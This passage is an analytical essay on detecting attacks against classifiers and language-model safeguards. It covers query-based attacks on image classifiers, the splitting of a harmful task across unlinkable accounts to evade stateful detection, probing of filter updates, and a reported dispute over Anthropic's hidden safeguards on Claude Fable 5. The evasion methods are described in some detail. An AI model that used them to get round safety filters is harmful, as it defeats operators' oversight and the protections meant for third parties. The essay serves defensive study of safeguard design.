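Lee and colleagues tested a system for detecting attacks on image classifiers in which an attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. The system looks for groups of similar pictures, then checks whether the classifier's probabilities for each group follow a pattern over time, since an attacker chooses each new picture based on the classifier's last answer. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%. An earlier system detected 97% with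 a false positive rate of 42%.

The second step is needed because harmless requests can also be similar. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, which a detector based only on similarity may mistake for an attack. The probabilities for those frames don't depend on earlier answers the way the probabilities for an attacker's requests do.

Even a 6% false-positive rate is too high for automatic sanctions when attacks are rare. If 1 sequence in 10,000 were an attack, the system would raise about 600 false alarms for every real one, compared with more than 4,000 for the earlier system. Operators could still use the alarms to choose which sequences to check more closely.

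The method may also transfer badly to text. An honest administrator will probably reword a question after each refusal. These requests are similar, and each depends on the previous answer, so both steps would point to an attack. A useful detector would have to consider how many versions someone sends and what changes between them. Three attempts that add facts about the testing contract are much less suspicious than 3,000 that add no such facts.

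An early detector compared requests only within each account, so attackers could defeat it by using several accounts. Comparing all traffic makes this evasion harder, but grouping similar requests doesn't establish that one person sent them. Sun and colleagues studied the limits of stateful detection for language models when a service can't link an attacker's accounts. In their setting, the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that honest users also ask about, so no single request is worth blocking.

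A service provably can't always identify an attack split across several accounts, however much computing power it has. Suppose several accounts each ask one acceptable question. They may belong to unrelated people, or one attacker may be collecting all the answers. If the requests, their timing and everything else the service can observe are the same in both cases, any policy must treat them alike. The service can then stop the attacker only by also blocking the unrelated people.

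Treating new accounts more strictly can work as a defense if attackers always use new accounts and honest users have long-standing ones. It fails if many honest users are also new or if the attacker can keep trying. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy reliably stopped the attacks while staying within those limits. In one comparison, the success rate was 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted and 99.4% for one who learned from which requests were blocked or allowed.

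The result applies to attackers who can get fresh accounts that the service can't link to one another, and to tasks they can split into acceptable parts. Stateful detection may still work against someone who sends thousands of similar requests from a few accounts. The operator needs information or control from outside the text to stop the harder attacks. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. They acknowledge that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

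### When the filter keeps changing

Frequent updates to the filter can make an attacker's knowledge out of date. Suppose an attacker needs five days to find a request that gets through, and each update blocks every request found so far. The attacker then has a working request for 25 days out of 30 with monthly updates, and for two days out of seven with weekly updates. If half of the working requests survive each weekly update, the average rises to 4.5 days out of seven.

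By comparing decisions before and after an update, an attacker may learn what the operator has changed, and perhaps which attack the operator has discovered. A new version may also allow an attack that the old one blocked. If each of 20 versions had an independent 5% chance of allowing a particular attack, it would have a 64% chance of getting through at least one, as with random retries.

Successive versions of a filter usually share much of their training data, so their mistakes are correlated. This makes a sudden new weakness less likely, but much of what an attacker knows remains useful. Updates therefore help most when they close weaknesses that attackers are using and the operator confirms that every previously blocked attack still fails. Changing the filter only to make it unpredictable helps much less. Releasing several changes together makes each one harder for attackers to identify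 but leaves known weaknesses open for longer.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to keep attackers from learning whether their requests had been flagged. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), users could see that a weaker model had replied. The system card, which covers the model's safety tests, described a different treatment for requests about developing the most advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage. Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness without telling the user, for instance by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

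Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said it hid its safeguards because visible ones can be probed and therefore have to be robust, which takes time. Hidden safeguards could cover a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

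A good argument for hiding the edge of a filter is that attackers who find it can stay just outside it, so the operator has to block a wide margin of harmless requests as well. If the edge is hidden, the margin can be narrower. Fable's original biology filter shows how many honest users a wide margin can affect, although Anthropic's stated reason in that case was the danger of misuse. Silently reducing the quality of answers also gives automated attacks no clear sign of success or failure. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, a slight drop in quality is much harder to measure than a refusal.

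The argument for telling users when a safeguard is active is that hiding it from attackers also hides it from honest researchers whom it affects by mistake. These researchers don't know to appeal, switch to another model or check the answer more carefully. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that user complaints had made earlier classifiers more precise, and that hidden ones would lose this correction and could grow broader without outsiders noticing. Anyone working near the restricted area would also have reason to doubt every poor answer, even if the safeguard never affected them. Understanding AI reported a related worry that researchers wouldn't be able to benchmark the model properly.

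Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would use its best model for advanced AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Disclosing the limits doesn't answer that objection. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, separated the restriction from its concealment. He considered the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why the company hadn't used the same kind of filter for AI research.

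Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, with a reason given to developers using the API. Goldman reports that Anthropic also warned users they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message.

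Anthropic's statements don't include the numbers needed to compare how the two designs affect honest users. The 0.03% estimate doesn't separate mistakes from correct detections, and the warning about false positives included no figure. At 10 million requests a day, the hidden safeguard would affect 3,000. Suppose 1,000 of those were mistakes, and an equally protective visible safeguard would make 8,000 mistakes. The hidden version would then do less direct harm to honest users only if an unnoticed mistake were less than eight times as bad as a visible one. That is plausible when the question is casual, but not when a researcher builds months of work on a deliberately weakened answer.

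Delayed notice might preserve some of the benefit of secrecy. If users learned a day later that a safeguard had weakened an answer, an attacker who needed ten answers in sequence would have to wait ten days. Honest users could still appeal and redo the work. But an attacker with many accounts could test several versions at once, and honest users would still spend a day relying on an answer the operator knew was worse.
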